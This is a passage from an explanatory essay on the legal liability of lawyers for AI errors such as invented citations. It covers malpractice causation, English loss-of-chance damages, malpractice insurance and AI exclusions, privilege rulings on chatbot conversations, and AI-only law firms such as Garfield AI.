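Real clients face the same obstacle. Fortune reports that an Alabama family lost a trust dispute and that the state's highest court dismissed their appeal because of fake citations. The family would have to show that the appeal deserved to succeed. In Michigan, a patient suing a hospital failed to get a new trial after his lawyer twice relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the lawyer must pay "actual damages and expenses", but these are presumably the hospital's. Affable Avenue lost by default in *Flycatcher* because of its lawyer's conduct,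 so it can at least show clearly how the lawyer caused the judgment. It would still have to prove that it had a good defence to the toy company's claims, which no court has heard.

### What a 40% chance is worth in England

English courts compensate a client for a lost lawsuit by valuing the chance that it would have succeeded. In *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958), solicitors let the time limit pass on a widow's claim over her husband's death. She could have recovered at most £3,000, and the court awarded her £2,000 without deciding whether she would have won. If the bakery were in England and its claim had a 40% chance of success, it could expect damages of 40% of the claim's value.

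| Chance that the bakery would have beaten the landlord | Usual American result | English result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | $0 | $200,000 |
| 60% | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| 90% | $500,000 | $450,000 |

Clients with weak claims recover more under the English rule than under the American rule, while clients with strong claims recover less. Suppose ten clients each have a 40% chance of winning $500,000. With competent lawyers, about four would have won, for a total of $2 million. If their lawyers ruin all ten cases, the clients recover $2 million in total under the English rule and nothing under the American rule. If each client instead had a 60% chance, the English total would be $3 million, again matching what they would have won on average, and the American total would be $5 million. Malpractice liability under the American rule therefore gives a firm that files long shots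 very little financial reason to check its briefs.

English clients can recover a percentage of what they lost only if the prospect was real and substantial, and they must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done. In *Perry v Raleys* (2019), a former miner sued his solicitors over a compensation claim he never made. The Supreme Court held that he first had to prove he would have made an honest claim, and he lost because the trial judge had found that he could not prove this.

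The difference also matters for contracts. Suppose the firm's AI tool drafts the bakery's next lease so that the bakery must pay for roof repairs, nobody notices, and the bakery pays $80,000 for a roof. In America, the owner must usually prove that the landlord would probably have agreed to a better clause, or that she would have rented elsewhere. In England, under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), she needs to prove only that she would have asked for a better clause and that there was a substantial chance the landlord would have agreed.

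### Must a careful lawyer check, or must a careful lawyer use AI?

Courts and regulators now leave little doubt that reasonable lawyers check their citations. Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) covers a ruling in which the court called it "a fundamental duty" to read authorities and confirm that they support the argument. Florida's new signature rule and California's Senate Bill 574 support the same standard. Under the introduction to the Model Rules, breaching the conduct rules does not by itself entitle a client to damages, but it can be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care. From January 2027, a California lawyer will therefore find it hard to argue that reasonable lawyers don't verify every citation in a court paper. The defence firm Wilson Elser also expects claims against lawyers who let others use AI without supervising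 them.

A duty to *use* AI is less developed. The ABA committee thought one conceivable in the future, and Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026) notes that some states have suggested competence may require becoming familiar with AI tools. Courts have moved ahead of an industry before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

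Lawyers have some protection from that reasoning because courts usually measure them against what competent lawyers actually do. That protection weakens as practice changes. Snape's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (2026) cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. But a client would need evidence about the particular task, since using a chatbot to tidy emails doesn't establish a custom of using AI for research.

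Even then, causation would limit the claim. If a lawyer searching by hand missed an adverse ruling that an AI search would have found, finding it would not have won the bakery its case. The bakery would have learned earlier that the case was hopeless, so its loss would be the legal fees it spent in the meantime.

### Few public lawsuits, more claims to insurers

Clients do not seem to have brought many malpractice suits over AI errors. There is no well-known case in which a named client has sued over an invented citation and won damages, and even pending suits are hard to find. Several reported cases involve malpractice claims or AI errors, but not a client suing over a lawyer's AI errors. The $625,000 malpractice judgment against the suspended Cleveland lawyer came from a couple's dispute with a roofing company and had nothing to do with her fake citations. In Tennessee, a Memphis law firm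 sued the large firm Baker Donelson for malpractice over an employment case that had cost it more than $3.6 million. The made-up quotations were in the Memphis firm's own filings, and the judge ordered it to pay Baker Donelson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026). The Russell Firm's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* describes a Florida lawsuit between businesses in which one side accuses the other of filing a complaint full of AI errors.

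Insurers see disputes that never reach court. In a survey published in May 2026, the insurance broker EPIC questioned 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning American law firms. Seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Snape reports that in earlier surveys, insurers had worried about AI but had not seen any claims.

The survey doesn't measure how many claims there were, what the lawyers had done wrong or whether anyone paid, so a rise from one claim to three would count as an increase. The insurers' main clients also differ from the lawyers in the sanctions cases. Stanford CIS studied 114 cases of AI hallucinations involving lawyers and found that the lawyers were overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. Big firms' largest malpractice claims come from deals. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026)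 reports that the surveyed insurers had 15 claims of $100 million or more, and only one appears to have involved litigation. An AI error in a merger agreement could therefore cost an insurer far more than an invented case citation, and it would probably surface years later.

Delay partly explains the lack of reported suits by clients. Clients usually wait to sue until they know what the error has cost them, and many of the 2025 and 2026 cases are unfinished. Quiet settlements account for some of the rest. In other cases, the loss is too small to justify a second lawsuit, or the court caught the error before it did much harm, as in *Farris*, where a new lawyer started again.

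### What a lawyer's policy pays

A client who wins a malpractice judgment may still not be paid. By the time of her disciplinary hearing, the Cleveland lawyer owed more than $647,000 and had paid none of the court-ordered penalties, according to Court News Ohio. Clients depend heavily on professional liability insurance, which covers compensation for a lawyer's negligence and the cost of defending the claim.

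Oregon's compulsory cover for lawyers comes from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund. The *2026 PLF Primary Coverage Plan* (2026) covers sums that a lawyer legally owes as "Damages", meaning money that compensates for a loss. If the bakery proves that it would have won its $500,000, its claim falls within that definition.

The fund does not cover fines or sanctions. Heather Bowman, its general counsel, explains in the fund's newsletter *inBrief* (2026) that sanctions exist to punish and deter, so insuring them would weaken the deterrent and create a moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Commercial policies have similar wording. The Bar Plan (2026), a mutual insurer, excludes fines, penalties, sanctions and fees imposed under laws or rules of procedure. A payment may count as a sanction even if it is called something else. Carlton Fields,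 a law firm, describes a case in which the Sixth Circuit held that an order to pay the other side's legal fees under a federal education law was a sanction, so the lawyers' insurer owed nothing.

Oregon makes one exception. If a court sanctions only the client, and the lawyer's mere negligence caused the sanction, the fund may pay it. The fund won't pay if the court based the sanction even partly on the lawyer's bad faith, dishonesty or misrepresentation. The Tenth Circuit's new rule, which allows sanctions against clients, may make this exception apply more often.

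Insurers also differ on whether to pay for a lawyer's defence against sanctions. The Oregon fund will defend the lawyer but not pay the penalty. Under a narrower policy described in the law firm Wiley's *Sanctions Carve-Out Bars Coverage for Show Cause Order Issued to Attorney*, the insurer could also refuse to defend the lawyer, because the judge's order to show cause didn't seek damages.

Insurance can cover a client's loss even when the loss resulted from a sanction. Wiley's *Utah Federal Court Holds That Malpractice Claim "Resulting From" Sanctions* reports that, in a 2023 case, a federal court in Utah held that an insurer could not use its sanctions exclusion against a client who had sued a sanctioned law firm, because the client wanted compensation for the violation's consequences, not repayment of the sanction. On that reasoning, the bakery's lead lawyer pays the $3,000 fine personally,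 while the insurer covers the lost $500,000 claim.

Fees the client has paid are another gap in coverage. In one of the Oregon plan's examples, a lawyer carelessly lets a client lose by default and bills $2,500 for getting the default set aside. The client pays, then sues for the money back, and the fund won't cover the claim. A firm that charged the bakery for replacing the brief that cited the invented case would be in the same position.

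The fund's cover may also be less than the client's loss. Its *Coverage Plan* page gives a limit of $300,000 per claim, including defence costs, with another $75,000 for defence alone. Suppose defending one lawyer costs $150,000 and the bakery wins its full $500,000. If the extra allowance is used first, the remaining $75,000 of defence costs comes out of the limit, leaving $225,000 for the bakery. It would have to collect the other $275,000 from the lawyer, the firm or any additional insurance they bought.

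### Silence and false answers

Suppose the bakery's lead lawyer realises in November 2026 that *Harlow Bakeries* doesn't exist, tells nobody, and renews the firm's insurance in January 2027. The bakery sues in March. Most lawyers' policies cover claims made during the policy year, so the 2026 policy probably won't cover this one. The 2027 policy may not either. Oregon's plan, for example, covers earlier work only if, when the plan year began, the lawyer did not know of facts that could reasonably lead to a claim.

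A lawyer in this position should tell the insurer at once. Insurers have reason to welcome early notice, because a mistake can sometimes be repaired before it becomes a claim. The Oregon fund may spend money on such repairs, perhaps by helping to get a dismissed case reopened. But lawyers should be careful how they admit a mistake. The judges in *Fletcher* and *LNU* wanted prompt candour, while the Oregon plan's list of lawyers' duties has a section headed "No Voluntary Payments, Admissions, or Representations". Lawyers have a duty to correct a false citation in court, and no policy can sensibly forbid that, but it is better to get the insurer's agreement before telling the client "we owe you $500,000".

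Insurance applications create a separate risk. Eileen Garczynski, who runs the EPIC survey, told Snape that many insurers now ask firms supplementary questions about AI, even where the standard application form doesn't mention it. The bakery's firm might answer "yes" when asked whether a lawyer checks all AI output against original sources, and the insurer might learn two years later that nobody did.

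In most American states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the beginning if a false answer on the application was material, which roughly means that the truth would have changed the insurer's decision to offer coverage or the price. A client with a valid claim could then have no policy to collect from. The insurer would have to prove more than one skipped check, because an honest description of a firm's practice doesn't become false whenever an employee ignores it. If it is true, "All lawyers must verify AI output, and we audit a sample each month" is a safer answer than "yes".

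Even without a false answer, insurers may have an argument for denying coverage to lawyers who check nothing. Bassingthwaighte, in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, warns that an insurer could treat blind reliance on a tool as an intentional act, or as something other than a "professional service" and so outside the policy. Bassingthwaighte works for the lawyers' insurer ALPS, so the warning deserves attention, but the article cites no court that has accepted the argument. It looks weak for the bakery's brief, because only a lawyer can sign and file a brief for a client, and malpractice insurance is meant to cover carelessness. The argument has more force against a firm that offers the public a chatbot and lets it give advice by itself.

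If courts accepted that failing to check AI-drafted work is an intentional act, the client would bear much of the cost, since the most careless lawyers would have the least insurance. A sanctions ruling could make this worse. An insurer could cite Judge Castel's reasoning in *Mata*, that signing without any inquiry is bad faith, to argue that the lawyer acted intentionally.

### AI exclusions

Much of the news about AI exclusions concerns a different kind of insurance, general liability, which covers ordinary business accidents, such as a visitor slipping in the firm's lobby, and some claims over defamation or advertising. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard general liability wording that many American insurers use, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40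 48, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, which it defines as a trained system able to create content or responses. A broader form, CG 40 47, lets insurers exclude AI more generally, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an insurance agents' association. A third form applies to bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work. By July, insurers were increasingly filing to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

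These forms change general liability policies, not lawyers' malpractice policies. If a chatbot on the law firm's website defamed the landlord, CG 40 48 could leave the firm without coverage, but the form would not affect the bakery's claim over the brief.

Exclusions in malpractice policies are rarer and matter much more to clients. None of the 22 exclusions listed in Oregon's 2026 plan has AI in its title. But the plan has exclusions for confidential information, computer systems and cyber losses, so a lawyer who leaks a client's papers through an AI tool might need separate cyber insurance. In the commercial market, a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* said that the vast majority of law firm policies have no express AI exclusion. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial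 Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that a policy with such an exclusion may not cover a suit over hallucinated citations.

Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that brokers had seen some sweeping AI exclusions on lawyers' policies and expected more. It named Hamilton, which began adding broad AI exclusions to professional liability forms in 2024, and W. R. Berkley. Berkley has drafted a broad exclusion for incidents traceable to developing, deploying or using AI, even if someone only alleges that AI was involved. One broker said insurers had held back from adding exclusions partly to protect long relationships with customers.

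The main danger is how broad this language is. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy for claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. The exclusion applies to defence costs as well as damages. Suppose the bakery's lawyers missed the deadline to sue because somebody wrote the wrong date in a diary, and then drafted the late complaint with an AI tool. The insurer could argue that the claim involves AI, even though the diary error caused the loss. Because the exclusion includes "alleged" use, a client who wrongly accuses the firm of using AI might also trigger it. Courts generally read ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour, but the phrase "in any way" is not very ambiguous.

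A firm can sometimes negotiate the exclusion, for example by asking the insurer to limit it to output that no lawyer reviewed, though that would invite a dispute over what counts as review. More than two-thirds of legal professionals use generative AI, so a firm that accepts the broad exclusion is likely to be uninsured for much of its work.

### Cover written for AI errors

Most professional liability policies still don't mention AI, according to Insurance Insider US. Some insurers have begun to cover it explicitly, but with a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum payout for one type of claim. A $1 million policy with a $100,000 sub-limit for AI would pay the bakery at most $100,000 of its $500,000. The client may be better off with a policy that doesn't mention AI if the insurer ends up having to pay the claim in full.

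Other products insure the software's accuracy. In January 2025 the ABA Journal described a guarantee that Orbital Witness, a London company whose AI reviews property documents, had arranged with First Title Insurance. Clients pay a few dollars per policy, and the insurer pays if the AI makes a mistake. No one had yet made a claim. This arrangement may suit home purchases, because the documents are similar enough for an insurer to estimate how often the tool fails. Insurance for litigation is much harder to price, because each case is different and the loss depends on how a judge would have ruled.

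Crosby, a firm that uses AI to negotiate contracts for technology companies, announced in 2026 that it was looking for professional liability insurance for AI agents doing "autonomous legal work", according to the Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance to protect themselves*. Its lawyers currently review every piece of work, but its chief executive expects that to become unnecessary. Without that review, the insurer's risk would depend on the agents' own error rate.

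### Where insurance is compulsory

Insurance can compensate a client only if the lawyer has it, and most US states don't require it. Oregon requires lawyers in private practice to have cover from its Professional Liability Fund (PLF), which charges $3,500 per lawyer for 2026, according to its page *Who Qualifies for PLF Coverage?* Idaho also requires insurance, which lawyers buy on the commercial market. Some states without a requirement, including California and Ohio, make uninsured lawyers tell their clients. In England and Wales, solicitors' firms must buy cover that meets minimum terms set by the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

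| Place | Is insurance compulsory in private practice? | Minimum per claim | Most the minimum would pay on a $500,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Yes | $300,000, including defence | $300,000 |
| Idaho | Yes | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| California | No, but lawyers must disclose that they have none | None | $0 |
| England and Wales (solicitors' firms) | Yes | £2 million or £3 million, depending on the type of firm, with defence on top | $500,000 |

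The costs of compulsory insurance fall hardest on lawyers who work part-time or charge little. Where lawyers must buy from commercial insurers, those insurers also gain some power over who can practise. But the solo and small firms that produce most of the known AI errors are probably the most likely to go without cover where the law allows it. Telling clients that their lawyer is uninsured is a poor substitute for requiring cover, because few clients think about how they would sue a lawyer when they are choosing one.

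If a state requires lawyers to carry insurance but doesn't control the policy's terms, clients could be left with a policy that excludes AI errors. The English minimum terms allow only a fixed list of exclusions, for matters such as fraud and war, and AI isn't on it. They also stop the insurer from cancelling the policy over a false answer to its questions, even a dishonest one. The insurer has to pay the client first and can then try to recover the money from whoever gave the answer.

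## Why do clients pay law firms when they could use the models themselves?

The bakery's owner could have asked a chatbot for the same brief that the junior lawyer asked for. She would have had twelve pages within minutes for almost nothing, possibly citing the same invented case. The firm mostly adds things other than text. It can file the brief, keep her conversations about it private and compensate her if it is negligent, and it may know the landlord's lawyers. In some deals she also needs a firm whose name strangers trust.

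### The right to appear

If the bakery is a company, its owner can't sign its brief in a federal court, however good the draft. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the US Supreme Court confirmed the long-standing rule that a corporation may appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. Courts generally apply the rule even to a company with one owner. If she never incorporated, she and the business are the same legal person, so she may represent herself. Many small claims courts let companies appear without a lawyer. In England, an employee may represent a company at trial if the judge agrees.

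Under the rule, only a lawyer can sign the filings and appear in court, but the owner can draft the filings with a model. The lawyer still has to read the cases before signing, so the owner saves some drafting time but pays for most of the review.

### Private conversations

Besides attorney-client privilege, American law has the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, though an opponent can sometimes get that material by showing a substantial need. A client who consults a chatbot may have neither protection.

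Bradley Heppner was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, which he had used without being asked to by his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected his claim that the documents were privileged. Rakoff thought it was enough that Claude isn't a lawyer, but he gave two more reasons. The exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Privilege also requires that the exchanges were meant to obtain legal advice, and Rakoff found that Heppner's weren't, though he thought this point was a closer call. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make them privileged. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him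 in confidence, he had given up the privilege over that too.

The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Rakoff, who rejected Heppner's privilege claim partly because Claude isn't a lawyer, first announced his decision in court on 10 February 2026. On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. Sohyon Warner was suing over her employment without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused the demand. He held that people who represent themselves can claim work product protection, and that sharing material forfeits it only if the material goes to an opponent or is shared in a way likely to reach one. Warner kept her protection partly because, he wrote, ChatGPT and similar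 programs are "tools, not persons".

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) explained the difference more fully. The federal civil rule protects material prepared "by or for" a party, without requiring a lawyer's involvement, but Heppner's case was criminal. Heppner also had lawyers and acted independently of them, while a self-represented person is both party and advocate. She rejected the idea that a company's access to the data ends all privacy, because then no one with a Gmail account would have any. But she made the plaintiff name the AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential information, and barred him from putting such information into mainstream chatbots.

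| Case | Who used the AI tool | Did the work product doctrine protect the chats? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner* (federal court, Michigan) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Heppner* (federal court, New York) | A criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No |
| *Morgan* (federal court, Colorado) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but not the name of the tool |
| *Tate Group* (Texas Business Court) | A company with lawyers | Mostly |
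| *Assini* (New York state court) | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Shealy* (Massachusetts) | A party with a lawyer, acting on his own | No |

According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge in *Tate Group* expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner* but still ordered the plaintiff to hand over some pages of the chats and all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. In *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than their opponent, for his prompts, uploads and outputs, and Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena.

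*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues at Jones Walker, 2026) called *Heppner* the "lone outlier" among these decisions, but the court in *Shealy* also refused protection. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, it did so because Shealy had a lawyer but used ChatGPT without consulting that lawyer, through a third person who was not a lawyer. The position of people without lawyers looks fairly settled so far, although these are all trial-level rulings. A client who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot without consulting them runs a real risk of being refused protection, and the outcome may depend on the court.

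Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to the access to legal services that AI can provide. They read it as denying privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. That goes somewhat beyond Heppner's facts, because a translated conversation with a lawyer is still a conversation with a lawyer. But Rakoff's point about privacy policies would also apply to a consumer translation tool. He allowed that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent, much as an accountant helping a lawyer can.

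Clients therefore still get privilege only by involving a lawyer, and better models won't change that. Even under the more generous rulings, the federal rule gives extra protection to the mental impressions of lawyers and other representatives, but not to a party's own notes.

### Somebody to pursue

A client can sue a law firm or complain to its regulator, but can't do either with a model. Lawyers can't easily remove this recourse by contract. Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids an American lawyer to limit malpractice liability in advance unless a separate lawyer advises the client on the agreement. English solicitors may cap their liability, but not below the minimum insurance they must carry.

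### Judgment, and a name that lenders accept

Lawyers also make judgments that depend on things not in any document. The bakery's owner may have a claim worth $500,000 against a landlord who must approve her lease renewal in two years. Her lawyer may know that this landlord's lawyers settle late, after seeming unwilling to for a few months, or that the judge dislikes cases of this kind.

Models can supply part of this. In the Thai tests, the commercial models usually reached the court's verdict once they had the right law, so a client may get a reasonable forecast for very little money. But a public model lacks private history, such as the last ten settlements with a particular landlord. A law firm can use that history by connecting a model to its own files, as can a large company with a legal department and hundreds of old disputes. A bakery owner might have only one lease and a folder of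 emails. On this point, AI may help parties that already have records more than those that don't.

Reputation matters most when the reader is someone other than the client. Suppose the bakery borrows $5 million to open new shops. The bank may ask the bakery's lawyers for a formal opinion, a signed letter stating that the company exists, had authority to sign the loan agreement, and is bound by it. The bank relies on the firm's care, and in many places it can sue if the firm was negligent. A chatbot could write the same sentences, but nobody would be accountable to the bank for them.

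These opinion letters cover less than people tend to assume. In *Prudential v. Dewey Ballantine* (1992), a mortgage document gave the secured amount as $92,885 when it should have been $92,885,000. New York's highest court held that the borrower's lawyers owed the lender a duty of care because they had addressed their opinion to it. The lender still lost because the letter gave only general assurances that the documents were valid and binding, which the court did not read as a promise that the figures were right. A model given the loan documents would probably have caught the missing zeros, so the lender is best off with both a model's check and an opinion letter.

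### Paying for someone who can lose

Economists call legal advice a *credence good*, a term from Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) for something whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using it. If the bakery loses its case, the owner can't tell whether the brief was poor or the claim was hopeless. If her lease contains a bad roof clause and the roof never leaks, she'll never learn about the clause.

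A buyer who can't judge quality looks for a seller who suffers when the quality is bad. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011) tested this idea directly in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Sellers knew what buyers needed and could supply too little or charge for too much. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved the market a great deal, while letting buyers verify what they had received or letting sellers build a reputation helped very little. But the experiment's liability rule simply prevented sellers from supplying too little, whereas a real client has to discover the mistake and prove it.

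Some invented numbers show what this could be worth. Suppose a bad roof clause would cost the bakery $80,000, and a model working alone produces one in 5% of leases. The owner's expected loss is $4,000. A firm charges $3,000, lets such a clause through 1% of the time, and on average its clients recover half of what they lose. Her expected loss after recovery is $400, so using the firm costs her $3,400 in total, and she should hire it. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, her expected loss without the firm falls to $1,600, and the firm is worth at most $1,200 to her, less than its fee. For a deal with $8 million at stake, the same firm is worth up to $120,000 at the same error rates.

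If that is roughly right, firms should lose small, routine work to better models first and keep the large matters. Clients might pay somewhat more than these figures suggest, because most people would rather accept a small, certain cost than risk a ruinous one.

Clients have the least recourse for errors that nobody notices, so a lawyer has little to fear from an omitted ruling or a clause that never matters. The models may make lawyers more accountable for such errors, because the owner can now upload the firm's draft lease and ask what a tenant should worry about. The answer will sometimes be wrong, but it gives her something to ask the firm about.

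### Are clients paying for a monopoly?

*First Thing We Do, Let's Deregulate All the Lawyers* (2011), by Clifford Winston, Robert Crandall and Vikram Maheshri, gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that lawyers earn well above what an open market would pay them because licensing keeps competitors out and government policies add to the demand for lawyers. On this view, the rule requiring the bakery to use a lawyer for every federal filing exists partly to make it pay extra, which is easier to see when a chatbot can draft the brief.

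Defenders of licensing reply that the same rules create the accountability. The threat of disbarment would deter little if lawyers could earn as much without a licence, so part of the high price works like a deposit that a lawyer forfeits for misconduct.

The reply justifies some premium but doesn't show that the current premium is the right size. It also doesn't show that insurance and a duty of care have to come with a law degree, since a legislature could require both from anyone who sells legal advice.

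England offers a rough test of whether lawyers' legal monopoly explains why clients pay them. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of activity, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, but anyone can give most legal advice and draft ordinary contracts. English companies still pay solicitors large sums for that work, so the monopoly can't be the whole explanation. American companies with their own legal departments also pay outside firms, even though their in-house lawyers are licensed and could do much of the work themselves. Other reasons could include expertise, insurance, reputation or habit. The monopoly argument is much stronger for an individual with a modest dispute, who can't spread the cost of a lawyer across hundreds of matters.

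### What clients did in 2025 and 2026

The Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, a litigation software company, surveyed 657 in-house legal professionals for *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* (2025), and 64% expected to depend less on outside lawyers because of the AI abilities they were building themselves. Nearly 60% had not yet noticed any savings from their outside firms' use of AI. Spending figures are a better guide than these expectations, because respondents may not act on their expectations and Everlaw sells tools to their departments.

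Those trends had not reversed by the end of 2025. The *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, from the Thomson Reuters Institute and Georgetown Law, found that average profits at the law firms it tracks rose by about 13% in 2025 and rates by more than 7%. About 90% of legal fees were still billed by the hour. Clients who wanted lower prices mostly hadn't got them, but this doesn't show that AI has no effect on fees, because demand was unusually strong that year for unrelated reasons, including abrupt changes in trade policy and regulation.

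A firm's average hourly rate can also rise when it loses work. Suppose a firm bills a client for 600 partner hours at $900 and 400 junior hours at $500, an average of $740. The client then takes 200 of the junior hours in-house and does that work with a model. The firm's average rate rises 8% to $800 without any price increase, while its bill falls from $740,000 to $640,000. Average rates are therefore weak evidence about whether clients are replacing law firms with AI. Total revenue and profit are better evidence, and both were growing in 2025.

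Large clients can also put pressure on firms through *outside counsel guidelines*, the terms they attach to every engagement. A company can require a firm to ask before putting its documents into an AI tool, to say which tools it uses, or to stop charging for first drafts of routine contracts. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey of 1,702 professionals, most in-house lawyers wanted their outside firms to use generative AI, but about seven in ten law firm clients didn't know whether their firms did. A company can hardly negotiate a share of the savings from AI if it doesn't know whether its firm uses it.

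A client whose guidelines rule out paying for checking, on the assumption that AI has made the work quick, is cutting the part of the service it needs most. It would make more sense to ask for a fixed price and specify the review, such as having a lawyer read every cited page.

### Signing alone

An individual who uses a model and files without a lawyer gets the text but gives up nearly everything else a lawyer provides. Rule 11 treats that person's signature the same as a lawyer's. In one respect the signer is more exposed than a client would be, because the rule protects only represented parties from fines for bad legal arguments. Judges have often been lenient with people who represent themselves, but they don't have to be.

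Using AI also doesn't keep people from making procedural mistakes. The plaintiff in *Warner* won the dispute over her ChatGPT records but lost her own motion. She ran out of time to take the depositions she wanted. The defendant in *Assini* filed two requests to block the subpoena. Fischer granted one but denied the other because he hadn't filed proof that he served it as she had directed. She also wrote that his use of AI "frustrates the litigation" and warned him that breaking the state's new court rule on AI could lead to sanctions. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* concludes that people can be sanctioned for invented citations even when their chats are protected.

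Clients who use the models themselves also risk mishandling other people's confidential information. When Airbnb sued Alan Tillman over trademarks, the court's protective order required anyone using AI on confidential files to certify certain safeguards in writing first. Tillman, who was representing himself, gave a workspace in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder containing Airbnb's files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Kansas magistrate judge held on 2 December 2026 that he had broken the order. A lawyer could have made the same mistake, but Tillman had no colleague to ask and no firm to share the consequences.

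If the self-represented owner files *Harlow Bakeries* and loses, she has no malpractice claim, because no lawyer represented her. Hiring a lawyer for only part of the matter would be cheaper than full representation, and Model Rule 1.2(c) allows it if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. For two or three hours' fees, the owner could have a lawyer check the authorities in her AI draft and look for adverse rulings. The lawyer would owe her competent work on that part, and she would still be responsible for the rest of the brief.

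## Can a company without lawyers, or the maker of the model, be made to answer?

A bakery owner who files her own AI-drafted brief has no malpractice claim, but she might have a claim against a business that sold her legal help or the company that made the model. Her chances of success depend mostly on whether somebody accepted a professional duty to her before anything went wrong.

### Garfield AI

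Garfield AI, an English firm approved in May 2025, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) took eight months to approve it, according to the Law Society Gazette.

The client supplies the facts of the debt, and the system drafts a letter to the debtor for the client to check. If the debtor doesn't pay, the system prepares a court claim and guides the client up to trial. Because the system can't propose case law, it shouldn't lead to another case like *Harlow Bakeries*.

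Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry the compulsory insurance, so a client can sue the firm or complain to the SRA, as with any other solicitors' firm. Individuals and very small businesses can also go to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order a firm to pay up to £50,000.

The client must approve every step, but that is a weak check on legal errors. A café owner can confirm that a customer owes her £7,000, but probably not that the letter claims the right rate of interest, so that check falls to the solicitors. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Young planned to check live documents at launch and move later to sampling based on risk. If solicitors read one document in ten, about nine in ten of the errors will go out unless the client notices them, though the firm can learn from the sample how often the system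 goes wrong. That seems a reasonable trade-off for simple debts, where the papers are similar and the parties rarely argue about the law.

One contested case has reached trial. Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* describes a consultant who recovered £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court after spending about £400 on AI fees. Garfield, the AI firm, hired a barrister to argue the case at the three-hour hearing. Winners in the small claims court usually can't recover their legal fees, so a solicitor charging by the hour might have cost her much of the debt.

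In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which uses AI to analyse visa eligibility and routes to citizenship. According to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), no other country currently follows the English approach. LawFairy will test that approach harder, because a client who gets bad immigration advice may lose the right to stay in the country, which damages can't restore.

### Supervising litigation and conducting it

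English law reserves the conduct of litigation to authorised people, and anyone else who conducts it commits a crime. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, judges had to decide how this rule applies when a solicitor delegates the work. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026), a law firm used another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to claim unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and Peter Middleton, who had no practising certificate, signed the document setting out the case.

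In 2025 a High Court judge ruled that Middleton could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but couldn't conduct it himself under a solicitor's supervision. Under that ruling, a paralegal could draft a claim for a solicitor to approve, but one who ran the case while a solicitor looked at the file now and then might have been committing an offence. Many firms had paralegals running cases this way.

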